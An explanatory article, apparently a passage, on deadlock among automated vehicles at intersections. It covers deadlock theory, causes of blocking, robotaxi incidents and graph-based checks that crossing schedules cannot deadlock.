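# Deadlock in multi-vehicle intersection control: causes, detection and prevention

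## What a deadlock at an intersection is

A deadlock at an intersection is a situation in which each vehicle in a group waits for another in the group, so none can move unless something outside the traffic rules intervenes. It can happen even when every vehicle obeys the rules and none comes close to a collision. Human drivers usually resolve it by waving someone through or reversing a few metres. Automated vehicles remain stuck if their programmed rules include no way to resolve it.

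The standard example involves four cars at a crossing of two roads where traffic keeps to the right. The square where the roads cross has four quarters: south-east (SE), north-east (NE), north-west (NW) and south-west (SW). Each quarter is a conflict zone, an area that two or more paths cross and that only one vehicle may occupy at a time. A northbound car going straight enters through SE and leaves through NE, and cars from the other three directions follow the same pattern, rotated. In the example, the four cars arrive together, one from each direction, and each enters its first zone.

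| Car | Zone it holds | Zone it needs | Car it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | SE | NE | Westbound |
| Westbound | NE | NW | Southbound |
| Southbound | NW | SW | Eastbound |
| Eastbound | SW | SE | Northbound |

The northbound car cannot go until the westbound car goes, and following the last column leads back to the northbound car after four steps. This happened without any car hitting anything or entering a zone that another car held.

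Much of the research on this problem concerns connected automated vehicles (CAVs), which are self-driving vehicles that exchange messages with one another or with roadside equipment. In many designs, a computer at the crossing, called an intersection manager, replaces the traffic lights. Each approaching vehicle sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed and lanes, and the manager grants or refuses permission to cross (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011, *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management*). Designs differ in how much road one grant covers. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020) lists systems that give the whole intersection to one vehicle at a time, divide it into a grid, or separate vehicles only at the points where their paths cross, of which a standard four-way intersection has 16. Giving the whole intersection to one car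 prevents the four-car deadlock, since the other three never enter, but it wastes most of the space. Some designs have no manager, and the one in *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) also uses no messages.

### The four conditions

The theory of deadlock comes from operating systems, where programs compete for disk drives, files and memory. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) surveyed the problem and illustrated it with a drawing of cars blocking the four corners of a square. Each car stands for a program, and the space it occupies stands for a resource. The paper set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so a controller can prevent deadlock by reliably removing any one of them. Some of these conditions are much harder to remove from a road than others.

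*Mutual exclusion* means that only one car can use a zone at a time. This condition has to stay, because two cars in the NE zone at once would collide. It is slightly looser in computing, where several programs can read the same file if none of them changes it. A designer can make the zones smaller so that fewer pairs of cars need the same one, but each zone can still hold only one car.

*Hold and wait* means that each car keeps one zone while it waits for the next. A controller can remove this condition by admitting a car only when every zone on its path is available to it. The northbound car would then wait at its stop line until both SE and NE were available. The rule against blocking the box is a version of this remedy for human drivers. The remedy wastes space, because NE lies empty while the car is still crossing SE. Coffman and colleagues raise the same objection for computers, where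 a program may tie up resources long before using them. Reservation protocols reduce the waste by granting each zone only for particular times.

*No preemption* means that nobody can take a zone away from the car standing in it. To remove this condition, a car has to reverse, which it can do only if no other car has closed up behind it. Permission to cross is easier to withdraw than road space, but withdrawing it can be dangerous. Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, describe an earlier version of their protocol in which each permission expired after a set time, which prevented deadlocks. But if a car had stopped inside the intersection when its permission expired, another car could get permission to enter while it was still there. The revised protocol replaces the timer with a release message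 that each car sends after it leaves. Because a lost message could block the other cars indefinitely, they also use position data to calculate whether the car has left.

*Circular wait* is the ring itself. The classical way to prevent it is to number the resources and require every program to request them in ascending order. A ring then cannot form, because each member would be waiting for a higher number than the one it holds, and the numbers cannot keep rising all the way round. No numbering of an intersection's zones suits all four straight paths, which would need SE before NE, NE before NW, NW before SW, and SW before SE. If the manager numbers them SE, NE, NW, SW anyway, three of the cars can claim zones in the order they drive through them. The eastbound car reaches SW first but has to claim SE before it, and wait at its stop line until it has both. A zone again sits empty, but only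 because of one of the four directions. Controllers can also prevent the ring by fixing the order in which the cars pass, which engineers represent with a priority graph.

That leaves hold and wait and circular wait as the realistic targets for a controller, and both cost some capacity.

### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph has one node per vehicle and an arrow from each waiting vehicle to the one it waits for. For the four cars, the arrows run from northbound to westbound to southbound to eastbound and back to northbound, forming a closed loop, or cycle. *STCLocker* (2025), which presents a method for testing automated driving systems, defines a deadlock as a traffic scene whose wait-for graph contains a cycle. Coffman and colleagues draw a related graph with the resources as nodes. In the example, its arrows run from SE to NE to NW to SW and back to SE, which is the same cycle with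 road space in place of cars.

A cycle means deadlock because none of the four cars can move first. Each can move only after the car it waits for has moved, so none ever moves. Conversely, if every car in a finite group waits for another car in the group, following the arrows must eventually lead back to a car already visited, which closes a cycle. Coffman and colleagues report the general result that when there is only one resource of each type and the other three conditions hold, a cycle is necessary and sufficient for deadlock. Each conflict zone is the only resource of its type, because a car that needs NE cannot use SW instead.

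An arrow can also represent a car waiting for space that another car has reserved. *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory* (2017) describes two cars in one lane, where the rear car has reserved its path through the intersection and the front car cannot get a reservation. The rear car waits for the front car to move. If the front car's path crosses the space reserved for the rear car, the front car is also waiting for the rear one, so the two cars alone are deadlocked.

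The proof assumes that each car is waiting for one specific other car. It still holds if a car needs two others to leave, since that car cannot move while either remains. It does not cover a car that can choose its route. If the northbound car in SE could turn right and leave by the eastern road, it would not have to wait for the westbound car, and its departure would free all the others. Au and colleagues therefore use two definitions of deadlock for road networks. Vehicles with fixed routes are deadlocked as soon as they form a ring. Vehicles that can choose among several next positions are deadlocked only if other vehicles in the same group occupy every position that any of them might choose.

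The definition in *STCLocker* requires a cycle at only one moment, but some cycles end after a second or two because one car's rules make it give way after a pause. A cycle in a snapshot is therefore good evidence of a deadlock, but it is conclusive only if no vehicle's rules would later remove an arrow.

### Other ways for traffic to stop

Several other failures look much the same from the pavement and need different remedies.

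Starvation occurs when one vehicle waits indefinitely while others keep passing. Au and colleagues give the case of an alley that meets a busy main street, under a manager that handles requests in the order they arrive. Each time a car in the alley makes a request, some car on the main street may already have claimed a zone it needs. The graph has no cycle, because the car it is waiting for does leave, but another then takes its place. *Deadlock*, a University of Auckland course text, explains that starved processes lose out when resources become available, whereas in a deadlock the resources never become available. A manager can end starvation by favouring the car that has waited longest, but this would not free the four cars in the ring, because another car would still block whichever one it favoured.

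In a livelock, vehicles keep changing their actions in response to each other and none gets through. For example, two cars reach a four-way stop together. Both start, detect each other and brake, then pause for the same length of time and start again. A monitor that looked only for stationary cars could miss this, since the cars move between pauses. Pauses of random length would usually end the livelock, because one car would then start before the other.

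Gridlock is a deadlock that spans several intersections because queues block one another. For example, the queues from four intersections around a city block can each reach back through the intersection before it. This can happen even if every intersection has a good controller. Au and colleagues note that a guarantee against deadlock at each intersection is necessary but not sufficient to prevent gridlock across a network. They also prove that if every position in the interior of a network can be reached from every other, no group of vehicles can be blocked in all possible directions at once. But vehicles have particular destinations, and those on fixed routes can still block one another in a ring when there is free road a few metres to one side.

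A stalled car can hold up as many people as a deadlock can. In the wait-for graph, arrows lead to it from the cars behind, but none leads out, because it is not waiting for another car. Once it restarts or is towed away, the rest can go. In a deadlock, every car may be in working order, though faults can also start one. *A-DRIVE* (2022), which proposes a way for vehicles to detect and resolve deadlocks, lists failures of control, communication, positioning and clock synchronisation among the causes. A vehicle with such a fault may stop in the wrong place, where it and the others block one another.

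### Safety and liveness

In traffic, safety means that no two vehicles ever collide, and liveness means that every vehicle eventually crosses. Both terms come from research on proving programs correct. Owicki and Lamport (1982), in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, describe a safety property as the claim that something bad never happens and a liveness property as the claim that something good eventually does.

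A controller that keeps every car at its stop line forever is perfectly safe because no cars can collide, but it fails liveness completely. Engineers who tested it only by counting collisions would miss this failure. A similar problem can arise in practice, since a rule that makes a car stop in any uncertain situation may well prevent collisions while adding arrows to the wait-for graph.

Safety and liveness also require different evidence. A recording of a crash is enough to refute a claim of safety. Refuting liveness takes more than a recording, however long, because a car that has waited for an hour might still get through in the next minute. An investigator has to show from the rules that the wait can never end, and a cycle in the wait-for graph proves this when the cars have no other options.

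Owicki and Lamport class the absence of deadlock as a safety property, because deadlock is a bad state that a program should never enter. Traffic researchers tend to use "safety" only for collisions and similar dangers, as in *STCLocker*, where the aim is to produce deadlocks that violate no safety constraint. Under either usage, freedom from deadlock is weaker than liveness, since the car in the alley is not deadlocked but still never crosses. Proofs of liveness therefore often need to assume fairness, which Owicki and Lamport define as every process getting a chance to make progress whatever the others do.

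Murray and colleagues (2020) present a protocol for automated vehicles that ensures safety in all traffic conditions, but liveness only in sparse traffic. This difference is roughly what one should expect, because a car can often avoid a collision by stopping, but it needs other cars to leave it some room to make progress.

### Prevention, avoidance and detection

Coffman and colleagues sort the responses to deadlock into three groups. Prevention means designing the rules so that at least one of the four conditions can never hold. For example, requiring a car to reserve its whole path before it enters removes the need to look for cycles. Avoidance leaves all four conditions possible but checks whether each request could lead to deadlock before granting it. Detection lets deadlocks happen, then finds and breaks them.

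The best-known method of avoidance is the Banker's algorithm. *Cooperating sequential processes* (Dijkstra, 1968) explains it using a banker with a fixed sum to lend. Each customer states in advance the most they will need, borrows in small steps and repays everything on finishing. Before making a loan, the banker assumes it has been made and looks for a customer whose remaining need could be met with the cash left. That customer could finish and repay, so the banker adds the repayment to the cash and looks for the next one. If every customer can finish in some order, the state is safe and the banker makes the loan. Otherwise, the customer has to wait.

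Dijkstra's example concerns computer storage. A machine has 100 pages of memory. One program may need up to 80 and has 40, and another may need up to 60 and has 20. The 40 free pages cover the most that either program could still request, so the state is safe. If each program takes one more page, only 38 are left, and each may still ask for 39. The state is now unsafe, because nobody can guarantee that both programs will finish. It is not yet a deadlock, because both are still running and one might return some pages early. Some unsafe states on roads are worse. Two cars that have entered opposite ends of a long single-track lane are both still moving, but they are certain to block each other unless one backs out.

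At the crossing, the manager would lend zones instead of money. Suppose the northbound car is already in SE, the westbound car in NE and the southbound car in NW, and the eastbound car requests SW. If the manager granted the request, all four zones would be full and no car could finish, so it prevents the deadlock by making the eastbound car wait, perhaps for a few seconds. The southbound car then leaves through SW, the westbound car follows through NW, the northbound car leaves through NE, and the eastbound car goes last.

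The Banker's algorithm is sometimes too cautious. Suppose the only two cars inside the intersection are both turning left. The northbound car is in SE and still needs NE and NW, while the southbound car is in NW and still needs SW and SE. Neither could have all its remaining zones now, so the algorithm classes the state as unsafe. Yet both can get through if the northbound car moves to NE and the southbound car to SW, because each then frees the zone the other needs. Coffman and colleagues describe the general trade-off. A check based on every step of every task identifies exactly which requests lead to an unavoidable deadlock. Using only the maximum needs produces false alarms, but it requires less information and runs faster, in time proportional to the square of the number of tasks.

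Programmers have made little use of the method. According to course notes from the University of Virginia, no known modern software uses it, and small maximum needs can be hard to work out in advance. The second point is less of a problem at an intersection, where a car's route determines the zones it will need. A bigger problem is Dijkstra's assumption that every customer will finish in finite time once the banker has met their needs, because a car that breaks down in NE does not finish crossing.

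Detection needs no advance knowledge of routes, but it must be followed by recovery, which is where cars differ most from programs. An operating system can abort one of the deadlocked programs and restart it, losing some work. Coffman and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the set of resources that can be taken back with the least loss. Nobody can abort a car with passengers in it, so according to *A-DRIVE*, the vehicles have to break the tie, or at least one of them has to yield and back away, which may be impossible with a queue behind. Coffman and colleagues already preferred prevention where the constraints were tolerable, although they admitted that there were no good measures of the losses involved. The case for acting before the cars enter is even stronger for road traffic, and detection is best kept for deadlocks that the rules failed to exclude.

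## How vehicles come to block one another

Vehicles at an intersection can block one another in five main ways. Designers may try to improve a controller by dividing the road into finer zones, having vehicles communicate more, or making them more cautious, which means stopping sooner and leaving wider margins. Each change makes some blockages less likely and others more likely. The table shows the likely effects and which of Coffman and colleagues' four conditions matters most in each case.

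| Cause | Main condition | Finer zones | More communication | More caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars claim zones one at a time | Hold and wait | More likely | Less likely if cars share their routes | Less likely at the stop line, more likely inside |
| A car gets permission before the car ahead of it | Circular wait | Little effect | More likely unless the manager knows the lane order | Slightly more likely |
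| Two cars both give way | Circular wait | Little effect | Less likely | More likely |
| A fault leaves a zone taken | No preemption | Either | Either | More likely |
| The exit road is full | Hold and wait | Little effect | Less likely | Less likely if cars wait for exit space |

### Cars claim zones one at a time

Dividing the crossing into zones lets several cars use it at once. If each car claims only the next zone on its path, the cars can end up waiting for one another in a circle, like the four cars above.

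If an intersection is divided into four quarters and each car fits in one, a ring of cars blocking one another can form only when all four quarters are full. This is because every path through more than one quarter, including a left turn, runs anticlockwise from SE to NE to NW to SW, so a ring has to include every quarter. An intersection manager could prevent this by never allowing more than three cars inside, provided the exits are clear. That limit doesn't work for longer vehicles. If two articulated buses turn left from opposite directions, the northbound bus can cover SE and NE while it needs NW, and the southbound bus can cover NW and SW while it needs SE. The buses then block each other even if no other vehicle is in the intersection.

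In a fine grid, an ordinary car covers several zones at once, as a bus does. *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory* explains that large zones waste space, which is a reason to use a fine grid, but that computation grows with the square of the fineness, so halving the width of the zones roughly quadruples the work. The fineness of the grid doesn't affect deadlock if every car has to claim its whole path before entering.

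Communication helps if it tells the manager each car's route, because the manager can then run a check like the Banker's algorithm. It also needs enough range. *A-DRIVE* describes a single-track road so long that two cars cannot detect each other until both have entered. The effect of caution depends on where the car stops, since a car that hesitates at its stop line holds no zone, while one that hesitates in zone SE keeps all other cars out of it.

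### A car gets permission before the car ahead of it

The two-car deadlock described earlier, in which only the rear car has a reservation, can arise when two northbound cars share a lane and the front one needs to turn left while the rear one needs to turn right.

1. The front car requests SE, NE and NW. The manager refuses, because a westbound car has already reserved NE and NW.
2. The rear car requests only SE, and the manager grants it.
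3. The westbound car leaves and the front car asks again. The manager refuses, because SE now belongs to the rear car.
4. The rear car cannot reach SE, because the front car is in its way.

Two cars in the same lane can block each other when the intersection manager schedules the rear car to cross first. The rear car cannot pass the front car, and the front car must wait for the rear car to cross. If the reservation is for a fixed time, the rear car misses its slot and the front car gets another chance to reserve one. The blockage then continues only if the rear car keeps obtaining a new slot before the front car does.

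Finer zones make little difference, since both cars have to cross the same patch of road just beyond the stop line. A longer radio range can make the problem more common by letting cars far back in the queue request reservations early. Wider time margins around each reservation also cause more refusals, so a front car is more likely to be refused.

The discrete-time occupancies paper removes this cause by having the manager accept requests only from the head vehicle in each lane. A car becomes the head vehicle when no car is ahead of it, or when the car immediately ahead has begun to enter the intersection. Detectors at the edge of radio range record each car's identity, lane and arrival time, so the manager can determine the order and ignore requests from cars further back. This also reduces messages and computation. However, a following car probably receives its crossing time late and has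 less room to adjust its speed smoothly.

Another remedy is to cancel the rear car's reservation, which is safe here because the front car is standing between the rear car and the crossing.

### Two cars both give way

Two cars can also block each other outside an empty intersection. Suppose their paths cross, and each gives way unless it expects to arrive first by at least some margin *m*. If they expect to arrive at times *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub>, car A gives way when *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub> < *m*, and car B gives way when *t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub> < *m*. Both give way when

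|*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>| < *m*.

With a margin of one second, any two cars due at the intersection less than a second apart will both stop. A two-second margin doubles the range of arrival gaps that causes this. A margin of zero would almost eliminate it, but a small error in either car's prediction could then send both cars in together. The cars need a tie-break rule that always lets one go and makes the other wait.

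Measurement errors can also leave vehicles waiting for one another under a first-come, first-served rule. *A-DRIVE* gives the example of cars that arrive almost together and each rank themselves lower because of a positioning or clock error. For instance, two cars might stop at the same moment, each with a positioning error that makes it record its own arrival 0.3 seconds late. If each records the other's arrival correctly, each ranks itself second.

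This is a circular wait, but it fits the rest of Coffman and colleagues' account only loosely, because neither car holds the zone that both need. Telling cars to wait until their path is clear does not help, because it already is. Communication helps more here than with any other cause. If both cars apply the same rule to the same two arrival times, they will agree on which goes first, unless the times are equal or a message is lost. Finer zones help only when the two paths turn out not to cross.

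### A fault leaves a zone taken

Small faults can cause deadlocks between cars that still work, whereas a broken-down car is stalled rather than deadlocked. *A-DRIVE* describes a case in which a car is supposed to wait at its stop line for oncoming traffic, but a control or positioning error leaves it beyond the line. The oncoming car cannot get past, so each waits for the other. The misplaced car may not detect that it is the obstacle, because its position estimate puts it outside the intersection. In another case, the map has no stop line, so the car has to calculate one. It may then leave too little room for a larger oncoming vehicle and have to back up.

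The main condition for deadlock is no preemption, because the other vehicles cannot move a misplaced car. A zone that stays reserved because a release message was lost is easier to free, since no car is standing in it.

With finer zones, a broken-down car takes up a smaller share of the intersection, but positioning has to be more accurate. An error of half a metre matters more when zones are one metre wide than when they are four metres wide. Communication lets a faulty car report its position, but a protocol in which no car moves until a message arrives can also fail when the message doesn't arrive. Caution tends to make this cause of blocking worse, because a car that stops wherever it is unsure can block a zone even if it is unsure only briefly.

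### The exit road is full

A northbound car with permission for its whole path might cross SE but have to stop in NE because the road beyond is full, blocking westbound traffic. The car holds NE while it waits for space on the exit road, which a manager that allocates only conflict zones does not control.

A car stopped behind a queue in the northeast quarter of an intersection can usually leave when the queue moves. The wait becomes gridlock if the queue extends around the block to the westbound approach of the same intersection, where the first car needs the quarter that the stopped car occupies.

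A manager can prevent a queue on the exit road from blocking the intersection by treating space on that road as one more zone that a car must have before it enters. The manager needs to know how full the road is, so communication with the next intersection helps. The discrete-time occupancies paper limits the speed of the second of two cars sharing an exit lane to that of the first, so that they do not collide just beyond the crossing. That rule concerns moving cars, so a standing queue needs a separate check. Caution before entry also helps, although wide gaps between queueing cars fill the exit road sooner. A 100-metre road holds 14 cars if each takes up seven metres, but only 12 if each takes up eight.

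### What has happened to robotaxis

Most of the recent public evidence comes from driverless taxis (robotaxis), and nearly all of it concerns Waymo, which Alphabet owns. No intersection manager was granting reservations in these incidents, so they are relevant mainly to the last three causes.

The best-documented incident began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped short of intersections where the traffic lights were off, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests that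 a backlog built up.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in driverless cars. The company reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 p.m. The cars had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest.

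Most of these cars were stalled rather than deadlocked. They were waiting for a remote worker's answer, not for another vehicle, and the worker was not waiting for them to move. Caution contributed because the cars were designed to stay put until they had an answer. The 96% figure does not rule out deadlocks, since a remote worker's advice could also free a car from a ring of vehicles blocking one another. It also does not measure how many cars the dark signals stopped. Waymo said the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so one stuck car could have produced several of the recorded stops.

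Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and that staff might have to free particular cars before others. Both would be true of a queue behind one stalled car as well as of a ring of cars each blocking the next, so they do not establish a deadlock.

Stalled cars can still do serious harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported after a hearing on 2 March 2026 that Waymo vehicles had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. It counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that number probably refers to stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

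The San Francisco holiday jam of July 2026 also seems to have involved stalled cars. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idled in heavy traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic. A full road may have trapped them at first, as in the fifth cause, but a car with a flat battery needs a charge or a tow even after the traffic around it clears. Both sources are trade-press accounts, and they contain no evidence of a ring.

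An incident described as a "standoff" in a headline may not be a deadlock. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) described three cars blocking a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third had apparently stopped when it sensed them. Waymo confirmed in a statement, reported in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, that two cars had made minor contact during a multi-point turn. The third car was probably waiting for the other two, but there is no evidence that they were waiting for it.

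Two incidents in Austin, Texas, come closer to a true deadlock. In one, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab, posted a photograph on 3 November 2026 of a Waymo car stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported Dowling's explanation that the Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane and a second Waymo had come up behind the Cybercab. The Cybercab could not move forward or back. If the Waymo in front was waiting for the Cybercab to move, the two formed a ring that began with a car in the wrong place, as in the fourth cause. But the Waymo may have been able to reverse, or may have been waiting for remote help. The photographs do not show which was the case, and the article does not say how the standoff ended.

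The other incident came to light about a week earlier. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted a video of a face-off between a Waymo, a Cybercab and a Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi. According to a fuller account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room and moved forward again without clearing the way. If that account is right, this was a mutual blockage, though closer to a livelock than a deadlock because the cars kept moving. It did not happen at an intersection, but a narrow street works like a single conflict zone with an entrance at each end. The article attributes the problem to the fact that cars from different companies cannot negotiate who goes first. It relies on a social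 media video and the description of the person who filmed it.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall with the federal road safety regulator over its cars' behaviour at manually controlled intersections, together with a separate recall about closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles in the intersection recall at 4,488 and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November. The fault involved neither a circular wait nor stalled cars, but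 the obvious remedy, keeping a car stopped when it loses sight of the officer, could lead to blockages if the officer has left.

No company or regulator appears to have published a count of true deadlocks, so their frequency is unknown. The nearest figures are for stoppages, and they do not distinguish a ring of vehicles blocking one another from a car waiting for advice. The CPUC at one time did not require detailed reports of stoppages. Waymo now includes stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the regulator but claims confidentiality for the data. It released the December figures voluntarily.

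Another state agency, the California DMV, has since begun collecting similar data. Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations" under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September. Robotaxi operators apparently have to give the time and place of each one, since the memo exempts only privately owned cars. An analyst could use those details to find cars that stopped together, but would also need to know what each car was waiting for, and where any human-driven cars were, to tell whether they had formed a ring.

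## Checking a crossing schedule for deadlock with graphs

An intersection manager that sets the crossing order in advance can check for deadlock before any car enters, because the order determines which cars must wait for which. *Graph-Based Modeling, Scheduling, and Verification for Intersection Management of Intelligent Vehicles* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) presents a graph method for this check. A book chapter by four of the six researchers, *Distributed Coordination and Centralized Scheduling for Automobiles at Intersections* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), contains the proofs. The manager needs to know each car's route and its place in its lane, and the method assumes that cars keep to their routes and do not overtake.

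### The timing conflict graph

Each node in the timing conflict graph stands for one car in one conflict zone. In the four-car example, every car crosses two zones, so the graph has eight nodes, such as "northbound in SE" and "northbound in NE". Three kinds of arrow connect the nodes, and each arrow sets the order of the two events it connects.

- A route arrow links a car's successive zones, as from "northbound in SE" to "northbound in NE".
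- A lane arrow runs from a car to the one behind it in the same lane, at each zone that both will cross. Its direction never changes, because the rear car cannot overtake.
- Conflict arrows come in opposite pairs. If cars from different lanes both need a zone, one arrow puts the first car ahead and the other puts the second car ahead.

The manager deletes one arrow from each opposite pair to decide which car goes first at that zone. The lane arrows rule out the blockage in which a rear car gets permission before the car ahead of it. According to Huang (2025), in *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management*, this works when all routes from one lane begin with the same zone. Any two cars in the lane then have at least one lane arrow between them.

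Once the manager has settled every conflict, it can try to turn the order into a timetable. Suppose car A goes before car B at zone *z*. Write *s* for the time a car enters a zone, *p* for the time it takes to cross it and *w* for the gap between the two cars. Then

*s*(B, *z*) ≥ *s*(A, *z*) + *p*(A, *z*) + *w*.

If A still has another zone *z*′ to cross, B also has to wait until A has moved on. With *w*<sub>A</sub> as the time A takes to get from *z* to *z*′, this gives

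*s*(B, *z*) ≥ *s*(A, *z*′) − *w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*.

In the chapter's experiments, a car took at least one second to cross a zone, *w*<sub>A</sub> was 0.1 seconds and *w* was 0.2 seconds. A northbound car that enters SE at time 0 can therefore enter NE at 1.1 seconds, and an eastbound car can follow it into SE at 1.2 seconds.

### A schedule with no cycle that still deadlocks

A usable schedule cannot have a cycle in its timing conflict graph, because a cycle would mean that some event had to happen before itself. But a schedule without a cycle may still be unusable, as can happen when the manager lets the four cars use each zone in the order in which they would reach it.

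| Zone | Goes first | Goes second |
|---|---|---|
| SE | Northbound | Eastbound |
| NE | Westbound | Northbound |
| NW | Southbound | Westbound |
| SW | Eastbound | Southbound |

Every arrow now runs from some car's first zone to some car's second zone. No arrow leads back, so the graph has no cycle. Yet if the cars follow this order, each enters its first zone and waits for the car in front, so they deadlock in a ring.

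The ring does not appear in the graph because the arrows record only the order in which cars enter a zone. The westbound car enters NE before the northbound car, as planned, but it stays in NE until NW is free. The second inequality accounts for this. With the gaps above, the northbound car must enter NE at least 0.1 seconds after the westbound car enters NW. In the same way, the westbound car must wait for the southbound car, the southbound for the eastbound, and the eastbound for the northbound. Together, the four delays would require the northbound car to enter NE at least 0.4 seconds after it enters NE, so no timetable exists.

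Two cars are enough to cause the same problem. Suppose the northbound car goes straight and an eastbound car turns left, crossing SW, SE and NE. If the schedule puts the northbound car first in SE but second in NE, the northbound car waits in SE for the eastbound car to pass through NE. The eastbound car cannot reach NE without going through SE, which the northbound car is blocking. The timing conflict graph again has no cycle.

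### The resource conflict graph

To catch these cases, Lin and colleagues build a second graph from the first, called a resource conflict graph. Each node stands for one car's move from a zone it holds to the next zone it needs. The northbound car's node is "SE to NE". A car that turns left through three zones has two nodes, with an arrow from the first move to the second.

The arrows between cars come from the manager's decisions about which car goes first at each zone. If car A goes before car B at a zone, the graph has an arrow from each of A's moves that starts or ends there to each of B's moves that starts or ends there. The arrow means that A has to clear the zone before B can enter it, so a delay in A's move can delay B's.

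In the table's schedule, the northbound car goes before the eastbound car at SE, so the graph has an arrow from the northbound move to the eastbound move. The other three decisions add arrows from eastbound to southbound, southbound to westbound, and westbound to northbound, which completes a cycle. This is the same cycle as in the wait-for graph but with the arrows reversed, because here each arrow points from the car that goes first to the car that waits.

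The manager can remove the cycle by changing any one of the four decisions. For instance, if the southbound car goes before the eastbound car at SW, the cars can cross in the order southbound, westbound, northbound, eastbound. The four conflicts allow 16 schedules, and 14 of them avoid deadlock. The schedule in the table is one of the two that don't. In the other, each car has to wait at its stop line until another car has used the waiting car's first zone, so no car starts. This schedule also has a cycle in the timing conflict graph.

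Lin and colleagues prove in the chapter that a schedule deadlocks if and only if its resource conflict graph has a cycle. An arrow means that one move has to wait for another, so the moves in a cycle all wait forever. To prove that every deadlock involves a cycle, they list every reason a car might be unable to move from one zone to the next. Either the car has not reached the zone it would be leaving, or a car scheduled ahead of it has yet to enter or leave one of the two zones. Each reason corresponds to an arrow into that car's move, so tracing the arrows backwards through a deadlock must lead to a cycle, as in a wait-for graph.

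If the graph has no cycle, every scheduled car can get through, provided that all of them keep to the order and move when they can. This test is more exact than the Banker's algorithm, which classes the two left-turning cars in opposite corners as unsafe although both can get through. Their resource conflict graph has four nodes and no cycle, so the manager can let them proceed.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Shenai and Kabeer (2020), two students who presented the 2019 paper for a university course and tried to reproduce it, list the main ones: messages arrive instantly and without errors, each car either moves at constant speed or stands still, and the manager schedules cars in batches. The model also places each car in one zone at a time. If two articulated buses made those left turns, the graph would be the same, with no cycle, but each bus would cover two zones and they would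 block each other. The same could happen in a fine grid where an ordinary car covers several zones. The proof also doesn't account for a full exit road unless the manager adds the space beyond the crossing to the graph as further zones. The check doesn't cover the messages that carry the schedule to the cars, so engineers have to verify those separately.

An equivalent test uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. As Shenai and Kabeer explain, the net for a schedule has places that receive a token when one car has made way for another. The schedule deadlocks exactly when some token can never arrive. In *Deadlock Analysis and Prevention for Intersection Management*, Tsou, Lin and Jiang (2022) based a later model on coloured timed Petri nets, whose tokens also carry data and times.

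### Building a schedule by removing arrows

The check can only reject bad orders, so a scheduler still has to find a good one. The scheduler in the 2019 paper builds an order one conflict at a time and runs the check after every decision. Its objective is for the last car to leave as early as possible.

1. The scheduler keeps all the route and lane arrows, ignores the conflicts and works out the earliest time at which each car could enter each zone. It also works out the slack, which is how much later a car could enter a zone without delaying the moment when the last car leaves.
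2. It looks at conflicts involving cars at the front of their lanes and calculates a cost for each arrow. The cost of letting A go before B at zone *z* is *s*(A, *z*) + *p*(A, *z*) + *w* − *s*(B, *z*) − slack(B, *z*). If this is positive, it is the delay that the arrow would add to the last departure.
3. It deletes the arrow with the highest cost, so the opposite order applies at that zone. If the resource conflict graph now has a cycle, it restores the arrow and deletes the opposite one instead.
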